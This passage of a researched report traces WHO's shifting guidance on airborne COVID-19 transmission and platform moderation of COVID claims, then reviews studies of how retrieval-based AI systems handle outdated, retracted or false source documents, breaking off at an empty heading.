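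The next day, WHO published a more careful technical brief, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020). WHO accepted that airborne spread was possible during certain hospital procedures, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe. It discounted a laboratory study in which the virus had survived in aerosols for three hours, because a machine had produced the aerosols. It noted that an analysis of 75,465 cases in China had reported no airborne transmission. This was weak evidence, because contact tracers can establish that two people stood close together but not what size of particle carried the infection between them.

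Near the end of the brief, WHO acknowledged that the American and European disease control agencies recommended airborne precautions for anyone caring for a Covid-19 patient. People who saw only the social media post would not have known that official bodies already disagreed about how careful to be.

### Where the 5-micrometre threshold came from

In its brief, WHO separated droplets from aerosols by size. It counted particles larger than 5 to 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets and said only those under 5 could stay in the air for long. *How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) traced the 5-micrometre figure back through the medical literature.

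Guidelines often gave no source for the 5-micrometre boundary between droplets and aerosols. The sources they did give tended to lead back to William Wells, an American who studied airborne infection with his wife Mildred in the 1930s. But Wells did not mention 5 micrometres in his 1934 papers. He calculated that droplets larger than about 100 micrometres reach the ground before they dry out, while smaller ones dry out first and stay suspended. In still air, a 5-micrometre particle takes about half an hour to fall from the height of a person's mouth.

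The 5-micrometre figure seems to have come from research on a different question. Studies of workplace dust in the 1930s and 1940s suggested that only particles of 1 to 5 micrometres reach the deepest parts of the lungs, where tuberculosis takes hold. Around 1960, an experiment with guinea pigs in a hospital's tuberculosis wing proved that the disease spreads through the air, and it became the standard example of an airborne infection. Randall and colleagues concluded that medical writers then confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air. The distinction matters for Covid-19 because the coronavirus can also infect the nose and throat, which much larger particles can reach.

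No document records the moment of confusion, so this part of the history is an inference from who cited whom. Some of the researchers had also campaigned for WHO to recognise airborne spread. But the physics doesn't depend on the history. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez et al., 2022) puts the true boundary at 60 to 100 micrometres. A particle of that size has between 1,700 and 8,000 times the mass of a 5-micrometre particle. The occupational medicine branch of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had the correct figure on its website while the agency's infection-control guidance used 5 micrometres.

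Both papers attribute much of the error's survival to Charles Chapin, an American health officer whose 1910 textbook taught that respiratory diseases spread by contact and at close range. Chapin had good reason to oppose the old theory that bad air causes disease, and his followers took the greater risk at close range as proof that droplets were responsible. But aerosols are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out. Keeping a distance reduces infection in either case, so the advice worked without revealing that the explanation was wrong.

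The mistake became harmful when officials used the explanation to choose other measures. For example, Jimenez and colleagues write that schools spent billions of dollars during the pandemic on plastic screens to block droplets instead of opening windows or having people wear masks. They cite evidence that the screens increased transmission.

### How the official wording changed

In July 2020 Lidia Morawska, an air-quality researcher in Australia, and Donald Milton, an American specialist in airborne infection, published an appeal to health authorities to recognise airborne transmission. According to QUT's *We ignore COVID-19 airborne spread indoors at our peril* (2020), 239 scientists from 32 countries supported the appeal, in fields ranging from virology to building engineering. Some hospital infection specialists objected that the conclusion was premature and would frighten the public.

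WHO's Benedetta Allegranzi responded at a press conference that the evidence was emerging but "not definitive", as KPBS (2020) reported. On 9 July WHO published a new brief that discussed outbreaks at choir practices, restaurants and fitness classes. WHO conceded that aerosol transmission in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out", but maintained that droplets and contaminated surfaces could also explain those outbreaks. It kept the 5-micrometre threshold.

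WHO then changed its wording in small steps. In December 2020 it accepted that aerosol transmission could occur outside medical facilities in particular settings, such as crowded indoor spaces, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). On 30 April 2021, a date given by Dental Tribune, it changed its public guidance to describe people inhaling the virus. In the new text, quoted by Latin Times, WHO stated that aerosols "remain suspended in the air or travel farther than 1 meter". WHO's update of 23 December 2021, *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2021), used the word "airborne" and described both short-range and long-range transmission.

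After the social media post of March 2020, WHO took 13 months to tell the public that the virus could float across a room, and almost 21 months to use the word "airborne", which it had called incorrect. By then scientific opinion had moved further. The 2021 review *Airborne transmission of respiratory viruses* (Wang et al.) suggested that airborne transmission might be the main way the virus spreads.

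The size threshold lasted even longer. According to Jimenez and colleagues, WHO's latest scientific brief on transmission as of March 2022 was still the one from July 2020. For several months, WHO's public page therefore included long-range airborne spread while its technical brief kept the old threshold. A grounded system with both documents on its approved list could have correctly cited WHO for either answer.

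One reason for the delay was the choice of experts. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes WHO's advisory group on infection control as mostly clinicians with a background in hospital infections. Randall and colleagues complain that it had several experts on handwashing and none on airborne transmission. WHO also commissioned a review that considered only whether researchers had found live virus in the air. Nobody had found live measles or chickenpox virus in the air either, yet both diseases were already accepted as airborne.

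Jimenez and colleagues suspect that embarrassment also contributed, since WHO had publicly called the correct answer misinformation. They quote an adviser to a national government who wanted an approach that would "allow [us] to save face". This is a single anonymous remark, reported by scientists whose view prevailed, but it suggests that labelling dissent as false while the evidence is still coming in can make it embarrassing to change position later.

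WHO began a consultation on terminology in November 2021, with members including Morawska, Milton and other scientists who had pressed for the change. It published the conclusions in April 2024 as the *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024). The report abandons any single size threshold and replaces the terms "droplets" and "aerosols" with "infectious respiratory particles", which covers all sizes. Inhaling these particles counts as airborne transmission at both short and long range. Disease control agencies in Africa, China, Europe and the United States supported the new terms. The participants still disagreed on some points, and WHO planned more research before changing its advice on precautions.

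### What happened to posts that called the virus airborne

Facebook's fact-checkers rated posts saying that COVID-19 was airborne as false. In late March 2020 a graphic circulated with the text "COVID-19 is confirmed as airborne and remains 8 hrs (sic) in air!" and a claim that everyone now had to wear a mask everywhere. Facebook's system flagged one copy for PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. Putterman (2020) rated it false in *Post saying new coronavirus stays in the air for 8 hours* and quoted WHO's statement about heavy droplets. The Philippine news site Rappler gave the graphic the same rating in April, partly because WHO still maintained that the virus was not airborne. Facebook's tool had flagged at least six copies there.

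Under Facebook's stated procedure, posts with those ratings received a warning and a lower ranking. Neither fact-checker reported a deletion. The graphic was also a poor piece of dissent, since nobody had shown that the virus lasted eight hours in the air, the CDC had not told everyone to wear masks everywhere, and the news article in the screenshot supported neither claim. Putterman noted that preliminary studies suggested the virus might be "more 'airborne' than initially believed". Still, the fact-checkers held the word "airborne" against the post, among other things, and a reader could easily have thought the rating applied to that word.

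Read literally, YouTube's rule went further. Until WHO changed its wording, a video claiming that the virus routinely spread through the air contradicted WHO on transmission. But YouTube's published examples of banned transmission claims, at least in the later version of its policy, were much cruder, such as that 5G phone networks cause Covid-19 or that the disease is not contagious. The policy also allowed exceptions for scientific and educational videos.

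Outsiders cannot tell whether YouTube or Facebook deleted anything merely for calling the virus airborne, because the companies reported total deletions but did not publish the deleted posts. There is also little sign that platform rules delayed WHO's correction. The scientists who changed its position argued in journals and the press, where the platforms' rules did not apply.

### The ban on calling the virus man-made

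On 8 February 2021, after consulting health organisations, including WHO, Facebook announced that it would remove the claim that Covid-19 was "man-made or manufactured". It warned that it might also remove groups and accounts that repeatedly shared claims on its removal list. On 26 May, Rosen announced that Facebook would no longer remove the claim "in light of ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19".

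Facebook's rule was narrower than the ban on the lab-leak theory that people often describe. It covered claims that the virus was man-made, but a natural virus that researchers had collected from an animal could also escape from a laboratory. It is unclear how strictly moderators kept to that distinction. After the change in May, Facebook no longer deleted these claims, but under its general policy fact-checkers could still review them, and those rated false would get a warning and a lower ranking.

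Official assessments have not converged since then:

- A joint study by WHO and China in March 2021 called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". WHO's director-general said on its release that all hypotheses remained open.
- In August 2021 four American intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural infection from an animal, with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence. Most thought that the virus was probably not genetically engineered.
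- The US Department of Energy in 2023 and the CIA in January 2025 came to favour a laboratory or research-related origin, both with low confidence.
- In April 2025 the White House redirected the government's main Covid-19 website to a page presenting a lab leak as the true origin.
- In June 2025 WHO's advisory group on the origins of new diseases concluded that the available evidence favoured spread from animals. It could not exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the information it needed.

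The origin of the virus remains unresolved. Facebook treated this open question as settled, which was a mistake even if the virus turns out to be entirely natural. Deferring to official sources would not produce a single answer today, because the White House and the WHO's advisers disagree.

### How much of the deleted material was false

In contrast to these two cases, the platforms also removed a very large amount of plain falsehood. MPR News reported that Facebook and Instagram removed 12 million posts between March and October 2020 under the rule on imminent physical harm. Most of the examples the companies published were false then and are still false, such as claims that bleach is a cure, that vaccines contain microchips and that the disease does not exist. Some were dangerous to anyone who believed them.

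But examples chosen by the companies don't establish what the millions of other posts contained. A fair estimate of the error rate would need independent reviewers to examine a random sample of deleted posts, and nobody appears to have published such an audit. Even a 1% error rate would mean that 120,000 of the 12 million posts were wrongly deleted.

Some deletions involved disputes over policy. Gizmodo reported that in September 2020 YouTube deleted clips of an interview with Scott Atlas, a White House coronavirus adviser who had cast doubt on social distancing. Viewers had an interest in knowing what a presidential adviser believed, whether or not he was right.

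Enforcement also missed many false claims. PolitiFact found that Earthley, a wellness company that had promoted a vitamin cream and an elderberry elixir as protection against the coronavirus, was still spreading false claims on Facebook nearly a year later. It avoided the filters partly by misspelling "vaccine". Sellers of remedies have a commercial reason to learn such tricks that ordinary users with honest doubts usually lack.

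Appeals provide the nearest thing to an error rate. Meta told its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its content decisions, that it had removed 27 million pieces of Covid-19 misinformation between March 2020 and July 2022 and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal, or about 5%. Many users never appeal, so the share of wrongful deletions could be higher. The figure also leaves out mistakes in the rules themselves, because appeals tested only whether a post had broken a rule. For example, an appeal in March 2021 over a deleted post calling the virus man-made should have failed, although Facebook dropped its rule against that claim two months later.

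## Retrieval experiments from 2020 to 2026

Early tests of grounded AI systems measured how well answers matched the supplied documents and assumed the documents were correct. Several years passed before many researchers measured what happens when the documents are wrong.

### Retrieval as a cure for outdated memory

A model's memory contains nothing that happened after its training. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced RAG in 2020 partly to address this, because replacing a collection of documents takes far less computation than retraining a model. They tested this on 82 positions, such as the presidency of Peru, whose holders had changed between 2016 and 2018. Their system correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and 68% of the 2018 leaders with a 2018 copy.

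Lewis and colleagues also used the 2016 copy to test the system on the 2018 leaders, and it got 4% right. They presented this as good news because it showed that the answers changed with the documents. But it also means that a system with an old copy will be wrong about nearly everything that has changed since.

### What a groundedness benchmark rewards

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Google DeepMind published in December 2024, has 1,719 tasks. Each gives a model a document, a request and an instruction to answer from that document alone. Other language models then reject the answer if it doesn't properly address the request. Otherwise, they check whether the document supports every claim, but not whether the document is accurate.

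Suppose the document is a 2020 guide to American administrative law that explains Chevron deference, the doctrine that courts should accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in 2024. A model that describes it as current law would pass, but one that warns about the 2024 ruling could fail because the guide doesn't support the warning.

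That is the right result for some jobs, such as summarizing a contract for a lawyer who wants to know what it says, even if its terms are unwise. But a member of the public who asks about the law wants to know what the law actually is. A developer who uses groundedness scores to choose a model for answering such questions may get one that is less likely to correct a bad source, which means a lower *r* in the accuracy formula.

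Engineers' lists of errors can have the same bias. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, sorted the failures of RAG systems into 16 types, from bad document splitting to arithmetic mistakes. They left out faults in the documents because they were studying errors that arise inside the system. One of the 16 types is relying on model memory instead of the retrieved text, even if what the model remembers is true. In their example, a model that couldn't find a company's total liabilities calculated a figure from general knowledge of finance, when it should have declined to answer. But the same label would fit a model that correctly relied on its memory instead of a withdrawn guideline.

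### Altered documents

In 2024 Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou directly measured the influence of wrong documents with a benchmark called ClashEval. They assembled more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, each with a passage that contained the answer, and then altered that answer, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly. They tested six of the best models then available, which replaced a correct answer with the altered one more than 60% of the time.

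The models were less likely to accept an altered answer if it was far from the truth, and more likely to if they had low confidence in their own. This offers some protection against gross misprints, such as a dose with an extra zero, but less against the errors in real reference works, which are usually plausible. Those models are now long out of date, but later researchers have kept the basic method of asking a question first without a document and then with one, to see whether the answer changes.

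### Documents that used to be right

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) used statements that had once been correct, whereas the false passages in ClashEval were artificial. It collected 317 reversals from dated official sources: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. Examples include the end of Chevron deference and the withdrawal of advice to take vitamin D with calcium to prevent fractures. Each reversal came with a question, the current answer, the superseded answer, and a short document supporting each answer.

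They first asked a model each question without any document and kept the questions it answered correctly. Then they asked again with the outdated document in front of it. The overturn rate is

overturn rate = correct answers lost after adding the document ÷ correct answers without it

A model that never had the current answer doesn't add to this rate, so the rate measures only the harm the document does. An answer too vague to classify counts as lost.

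Ahmed and colleagues gave the medical questions to two small open models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), with a plainly labelled document and no instruction to trust it. Qwen lost 37% of its correct answers and Llama lost 30%. When the researchers added an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, the losses rose to 75% and 66%. In each model, the instruction turned 19 more answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. Grounded systems usually include such an instruction, as GOV.UK Chat does, so the higher rates are more relevant to them.

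The label's wording mattered less. Calling the outdated document "most current" raised Qwen's rate to 61% when there was no instruction, but had no clear effect on Llama, or on either model when the instruction was given.

Larger models were no safer overall. With the instruction, the overturn rates for four open models ranged from 17% to 91% across the four subjects, with the highest from the 70-billion-parameter Llama in medicine. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model from OpenAI, answered 92% to 100% of the questions in each subject correctly from memory. A single outdated document then overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, or 89%. The model lost a smaller share of its correct answers in the other subjects: 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues don't state outright which instruction GPT-5.5 received, so it is unclear whether to compare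 the 89% with the higher or the lower rates of the smaller models.

The nine medical answers that survived are 11% of the 83, close to the illustrative 10% used for *r* earlier in the accuracy formula. Nobody has explained why medicine did so much worse than software. One possibility, which the study did not test, is that models are more confident about software because old and new instructions often appear side by side online. ClashEval suggests that such confidence helps.

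### When a document is worse than no document

When Ahmed and colleagues gave the same six open models up-to-date medical documents, each model answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly. With the documents, the models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had got wrong from memory, and no correct answer became wrong. The models followed both current and outdated documents, and showed little sign that they could tell them apart.

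A model's memory also goes out of date, so turning retrieval off is not a simple solution. Without documents, twelve models, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, correctly answered 88% to 100% of questions about long-settled medical reversals, but only 61% to 90% of questions about recent ones. The two sets contained different questions, so the recent ones may also have been harder for other reasons.

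These results make it possible to estimate how many outdated documents a system can tolerate. The 70-billion-parameter Llama answered 64 of the 87 medical questions correctly from memory, or 74%. With a current document it answered all of them. With an outdated one it kept only six correct answers, about 7% of the total, assuming that the outdated document did not help with questions it had already got wrong. If *s* is the share of retrieved documents that are outdated, retrieval breaks even when

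(1 − s) × 100% + s × 7% = 74%, which gives s ≈ 28%

When fewer than 28% of the documents are outdated, Llama answers more accurately with documents than without them. For GPT-5.5, which answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents, the break-even point is about 9% at most. The more questions a model can answer correctly without documents, the fewer outdated documents it takes to make retrieval harmful. All of these questions concern advice that has changed, so the thresholds don't apply to questions in general, where an old document is usually still right.

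Wang and colleagues suggest consulting documents only when the model's confidence is low. In an experiment they cite on general-knowledge questions, this cut searches by about 40% without any loss of accuracy. However, a model can have high confidence in something that was true when it was trained but no longer is, and this is most likely with recent reversals.

### Publication dates and end dates

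Software could in theory spot old documents by their dates. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the earlier rule stopped applying. They gave a model the same document, question and answer options twice, changing only the date on which it was supposed to be answering. The old rule was still in force on the first date but not on the second. They then repeated the test with the rule's end date stated explicitly, either in a sentence or in a small table.

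Each score below is the share of questions on which a model gave the old answer while it was valid, minus the share on which it did so afterwards. A perfect score is 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
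| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Dates alone helped little, and a human reader might not have done much better. A document's date shows only when it was written. A rule from 2015 still applies in 2026 if nobody has replaced it, which is true of many old rules. A model with only the dates has to recall the replacement and work out that it came between those years. With an end date, it only has to compare two dates, which the large models did almost without error.

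Ahmed and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the two large models. When they copied the activity that represented the earlier date into the run with the later date, the preferred answer moved back toward the old rule. Copying the activity for the document's own date, which was the same in both runs, had almost no effect. Parts of the model that carried this information also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. So the large models already had a mechanism for using an end date, but the documents seldom included one.

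Asking a small model whether a document is out of date is unreliable. In a separate test, the eight-billion-parameter Llama labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Although it had labelled the outdated recommendations correctly, it still lost 35 of 53 correct answers when Ahmed and colleagues told it to follow them.

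Another remedy is to keep outdated documents from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues built an index with one current and two outdated documents for each question, and a re-ranker that chose among the best search results. The re-ranker weighted a document's match to the question and its recency equally, and added a small bonus for wording about replaced rules. When the dates were accurate, it reduced the rate of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points in tests on law and medicine with the small Qwen model and GPT-4o, but the rate still exceeded 50% in all four comparisons. The re-ranker measured recency against the full range of dates in the index, so a gap of a few years between a rule and its replacement may have had little effect on the scores.

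The re-ranker made almost no difference without dates, and it never picked the current document when the dates were wrong. Even accurate dates can mislead, because the newest document on a subject is not necessarily the one in force.

End dates therefore look like the better remedy, but publishers usually can't supply them in advance because they don't know when a guideline will be replaced. Someone has to go back and mark the old document when the new one appears, so an end date helps only with errors the curator has already corrected. For example, the European advice on beta-blockers before surgery would have had no end date in 2012.

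### How far these results reach

The documents in the overturn tests were extremely short, typically a label with a year followed by the recommended action. A real guideline also explains its reasons and cites studies, which might make a model either less or more likely to follow it. The tests also gave the model only one document, with nothing to contradict it, whereas many working systems supply several passages at once.

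The samples were also modest, with the 30% and 37% coming from 53 and 51 questions. A language model graded the answers, though it agreed with human judgement on 185 of 200. Apart from GPT-5.5, the models tested for the overturn rates date mostly from 2024. The effect in medicine is large enough to leave little doubt that it is real, but the exact rates are a poor guide to any particular product.

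Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, came closer to a working system by supplying several documents that disagreed. They used the headings in official Australian leaflets for 1,476 medicines to write six questions about each medicine, on topics such as dosage and side effects. They then collected summaries of medical papers published between 1975 and 2025. Five open models answered the questions using five summaries at a time, which were either those that best matched the question, those that contradicted other summaries most, or those that contradicted them least.

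Javadi and colleagues report that the models' main score was on average 18.2% lower with the contradictory summaries than with the best-matching ones, although the scores they list for the five models imply about 12%. Scores also fell by about 9% with the least contradictory summaries, so most of the drop seems to come from using summaries that matched the question less well, and only a small part from the contradictions.

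The score is also a weak measure of accuracy. It counts the words an answer shares with the leaflet, so a correct answer in different words scores badly, while a dangerous one-word error barely lowers the score. The summaries spanned 50 years, but the experiment didn't compare old ones with new ones. The study shows that medical papers often appear to contradict each other, particularly since about 2010, but not how much outdated papers harm the answers.

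### Overruled cases and retracted papers

Commercial legal tools offer a more realistic test, because their publishers maintain the document collections and track which cases are still good law. For the 2024 study *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford asked tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters more than 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without access to legal documents but far more often than some of the marketing suggested.

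When asked what test American courts apply to abortion restrictions under the Constitution, the LexisNexis tool answered with the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. An accurate quotation from *Casey* would support that answer. LexisNexis publishes Shepard's, a service that warns lawyers about overruled cases, so the company already had the information needed to catch the mistake. The tools have changed since 2024, and their current error rates may be lower.

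Retracted papers are science's equivalent of overruled cases: journals have withdrawn them, but they often remain online. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models without web search the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers and asked whether each had been retracted. The models answered no for 82% to 88% of the papers, and all three answered no for 125 of the 161. Many of their explanations cited only the lack of any mention of a retraction in the abstract, which suggests that the models were looking for clues in the text and not drawing on memory.

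When the same models received the full text of thousands of other articles, they wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.1% of their usable answers, but some of these false reports included a detailed, invented retraction notice. Thelwall also asked the models whether the articles contained clear errors of method. One model reported clear errors in at least 97% of the articles from every journal, and the other two reported them in most articles. A system that used such judgements to filter its approved sources would remove most of them.

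Online tools can look up a retraction, but they don't always do it. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 for *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*. They chose 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and then asked whether and why the journal had retracted it.

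ChatGPT 5 did best, handling all five tasks correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Claude did so for 7, and the other four general chatbots for between 4 and 6. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are built for researchers, did so for none. SciSpace included 8 of the 15 papers in its overviews or article lists without a warning, while Microsoft Copilot included 2. Labenbacher and colleagues reported separately that OpenEvidence, a service for doctors that answers from medical literature, was fully correct for 2 of the 13 papers it could be tested on.

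Fifteen papers is a small sample, and the scoring was strict. An answer that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. A tool could also do well on the overviews by failing to find the paper. Still, the tools with the most scholarly sources did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that some of them rely on fixed databases that don't regularly pick up new retraction notices. If so, a general web search had an advantage because it could find news of a retraction that a closed collection of papers may not contain.

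Repeating a question didn't always produce the same result. In the test of nine tools, Consensus switched between right and wrong answers on about a quarter of the repeated questions. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes how Konradin Metze and colleagues tested 21 chatbots on a list of 132 papers. The list included 50 retracted and 50 unretracted papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt, and others by different people named J. Boldt. The chatbots were unreliable at identifying the retracted papers, and they also gave different results for the same prompt.

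### Whether an official source adds weight

Approved lists are mostly official and professional texts. If models give these texts more weight because of their tone or authorship, errors from them will be harder to correct in the models' answers than the same errors from other sources. A large study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, seems at first to show this.

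A summary on a health management site, *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, describes a test of 20 models on three kinds of false medical statements. Doctors inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. They also selected 140 false claims from social media and approved a set of short invented cases. The basic prompt asked the model to identify any incorrect medical information. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reported that the models accepted about 32% of the false statements across all three kinds. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives rates of about 46% for hospital notes and 9% for posts from Reddit, a discussion site.

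In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that a claim's truth matters less to these models than "how it is written". But the hospital notes and the Reddit posts contained different false claims. One note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, which sounds like something a doctor might say. The Reddit posts included well-known myths, some about putting garlic in the rectum as a treatment. A model could reject more of the Reddit claims simply because they were less plausible or because it had read rebuttals of them. The models also accepted few of the false statements in the invented cases, even though doctors had checked that they were realistic, which suggests that professional style is not decisive.

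Another part of the study is better evidence because Omar and colleagues repeated the same statements and changed only the justifications. The models accepted more false statements overall when the prompt added that a senior clinician endorsed them, but acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when it added that many people believed them. The endorsement itself must have made the difference. The clinician's endorsement had little effect on acceptance of the social media claims, which suggests that authority increases acceptance of plausible falsehoods more than notorious ones.

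In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) varied the authority of a source and the strength of its evidence independently. They asked four models to rate their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then showed each model a counter-claim that contradicted its answer. The counter-claim had one of four supposed sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and one of four levels of supposed evidence, ranging from a pilot study of 24 people to a large randomised trial. Each counter-claim kept the same wording in all 16 combinations.

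Four of the 12 claims were plainly false, such as that 5G phone signals break human DNA. Qi and Lerman conclude that the models were nearly immune to persuasion on these claims. This apparent immunity comes partly from their measure, which divides the change in a model's answer by the product of the authority level and the evidence level. A shift of two points counts as 2 when a Reddit user cites a pilot study, but as 0.125 when WHO cites a large trial. The unadjusted results in their appendix show that all four models moved further toward the false claims as the source became more authoritative. When the source was WHO, they moved one to two points on average, which is enough to soften a firm rejection but generally not to reverse it.

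The other eight claims were exaggerated or too absolute. One, for example, was that walking 10,000 steps a day has no benefit beyond 7,500. The models changed their answers on these claims much more readily, sometimes in response to a Reddit user with a pilot study. The appendix describes some of these changes as "backfire", meaning that the model hardened its position, but the main text reports no consistent backfire. The main text is probably right, because a model that starts by agreeing with a claim and then agrees less has moved toward the counter-claim.

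The effect of authority also differed between models. When the evidence was weak, attributing it to a professor or WHO moved GPT-4o further than attributing it to a Reddit user or a dietitian in about three quarters of the comparisons. For Llama 3.3, the figure was about a third, partly because less authoritative sources had already moved it a long way on some claims. An official name therefore adds some weight to a false statement, but how much depends on the model and on how plausible the statement is. Whether a disputed claim appears in the prompt may matter more than whether it is attributed to WHO.

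### Instructions and newer models

Better models might solve part of this problem. In the *Lancet Digital Health* study, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false statements on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted under 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%. Ahmed and colleagues found no such benefit from size.

The two studies gave the models different tasks, which may explain why their results differ. Omar and colleagues asked them to look for false statements, and a larger model has more facts to check them against. Ahmed and colleagues gave them a document and asked them to answer a question, and in the main comparison told them to prefer the document to their own knowledge. A large model can follow that instruction at least as well as a small one. If this explanation is right, a system could catch more errors by checking its sources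 in a separate step before it answers. But such a check can also raise many false alarms, as it did when the small Llama model labelled outdated advice.

The newest model in any of these experiments is the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. The results don't show whether models released since then are better at rejecting an outdated document or only more reliably follow the instruction to trust it.

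## Services limited to approved sources in 2025 and 2026

In an experiment, researchers choose the documents a model sees and know which ones are wrong. The organisations that run public services also choose the documents, but they often don't know which are wrong, and they can change the collection at any time.

### An archive that ends in 2013

Evrópuvefur, the University of Iceland's service on the European Union, opened in 2011, when Iceland was applying to join. By 2013 its archive held 742 editor-approved answers by 87 contributors. The membership talks stopped that year, and the service was largely inactive until 2026, when Iceland's parliament called a referendum for 29 August on whether to resume the talks.

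Einarsson and colleagues compared the archive with open web search before the relaunch. The service had no users yet, so a language model wrote the 287 test questions based on the current debate. Five social science students with a background in European affairs then completed 551 evaluations of 449 answers.

The reviewers flagged a source in 16 of the 262 archive answers they examined (6%), compared with 35% of the web answers. All the flags on archive articles were for age, the only complaint the form allowed, so the 6% doesn't show that the articles were accurate. Editors had vetted the articles more than a decade earlier, and the researchers assumed that vetting was sound.

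About 70% of the archive answers included a statement that the material was insufficient. The share was 87% among those that reviewers judged not to have answered the question. Einarsson and colleagues consider this close to what a public service should do and recommend expanding the archive rather than giving the model more freedom.

But a model can only report a gap if it detects one. It can detect that the archive has nothing on a subject, but an old article on the right subject gives no sign that anything is missing. Suppose an article from 2012 listed the EU's 27 members. The number would still be right in 2026, because Croatia has since joined and Britain has left, but the list would omit Croatia and include Britain. A model asked for the current members would probably repeat the list, because it appears to be a complete answer.

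The web answers had different faults. Reviewers objected most often to partisan outlets, opinion pieces and second-hand reports cited when the original was available. These faults were hard to detect from the answers alone. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as those without one (90% and 93%), and any difference in how well they read could have been due to chance. Reviewers considered 47% of the flagged answers publishable with minor edits, compared with 81% of the others, but they had examined the sources.

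The 35% figure reflects the opinions of individual reviewers. Only 82 of the 449 answers had more than one reviewer, and two reviewers independently flagged a source in just six answers. The reviewers could also see whether an answer came from the archive or the web, which may have influenced them.

### What the list of trusted sites changed

Einarsson and colleagues ran the questions with and without the web-search prompt's list of trusted sites, and found that the list raised those sites' share of citations only from 12% to 21%. The list came from esbvaktin.is, an Icelandic fact-checking project that a doctoral student built with help from a language model. The project grades websites by how much confidence they deserve, and the prompt listed those it graded highest, so a university's list of trusted sources depended largely on the judgement of one student and a model. The grades were of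 some use, since reviewers flagged 10% of the citations to esbvaktin.is, the most cited site in the reviewed web answers, and 27% of the citations to a broadcaster openly opposed to EU membership.

The system's choice of sources was also unstable. In the 287 web answers prepared for review, it never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source. In the test of the list, it cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. The test used the same model, questions and search tool as the main run, and a nearly identical prompt, but the two were run a few days apart and the test required citations in a fixed format. If such small differences can determine whether a service cites a country's main news source, an audit of one version of the service may not apply to the next.

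### The CDC rewrites its page on autism

The Icelandic archive became outdated because nobody maintained it, whereas officials introduced errors into the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) page on autism and vaccines when they rewrote it.

The CDC page used to state that "no links have been found between any vaccine ingredients and Autism spectrum disorder", as quoted in CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*. The new version appeared on 19 November 2025, according to Associated Press' *CDC website changed to contradict scientific conclusion that vaccines don’t cause autism* (2025). It stated that "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim" and that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link.

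Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told *The New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change, according to an article carried by POZ, a magazine about HIV. The CDC's group on developmental disabilities had no say in it. CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees in Kennedy's department had made the change without input from the relevant staff.

The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" stayed, with an asterisk. According to the original footnote, it stayed because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a doctor and the chair of the Senate health committee, which had examined Kennedy's nomination. Cassidy criticised the edit the next day without naming Kennedy. KFF Health News quoted him as writing that childhood vaccines "are safe and effective and will not cause autism".

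### What the studies show

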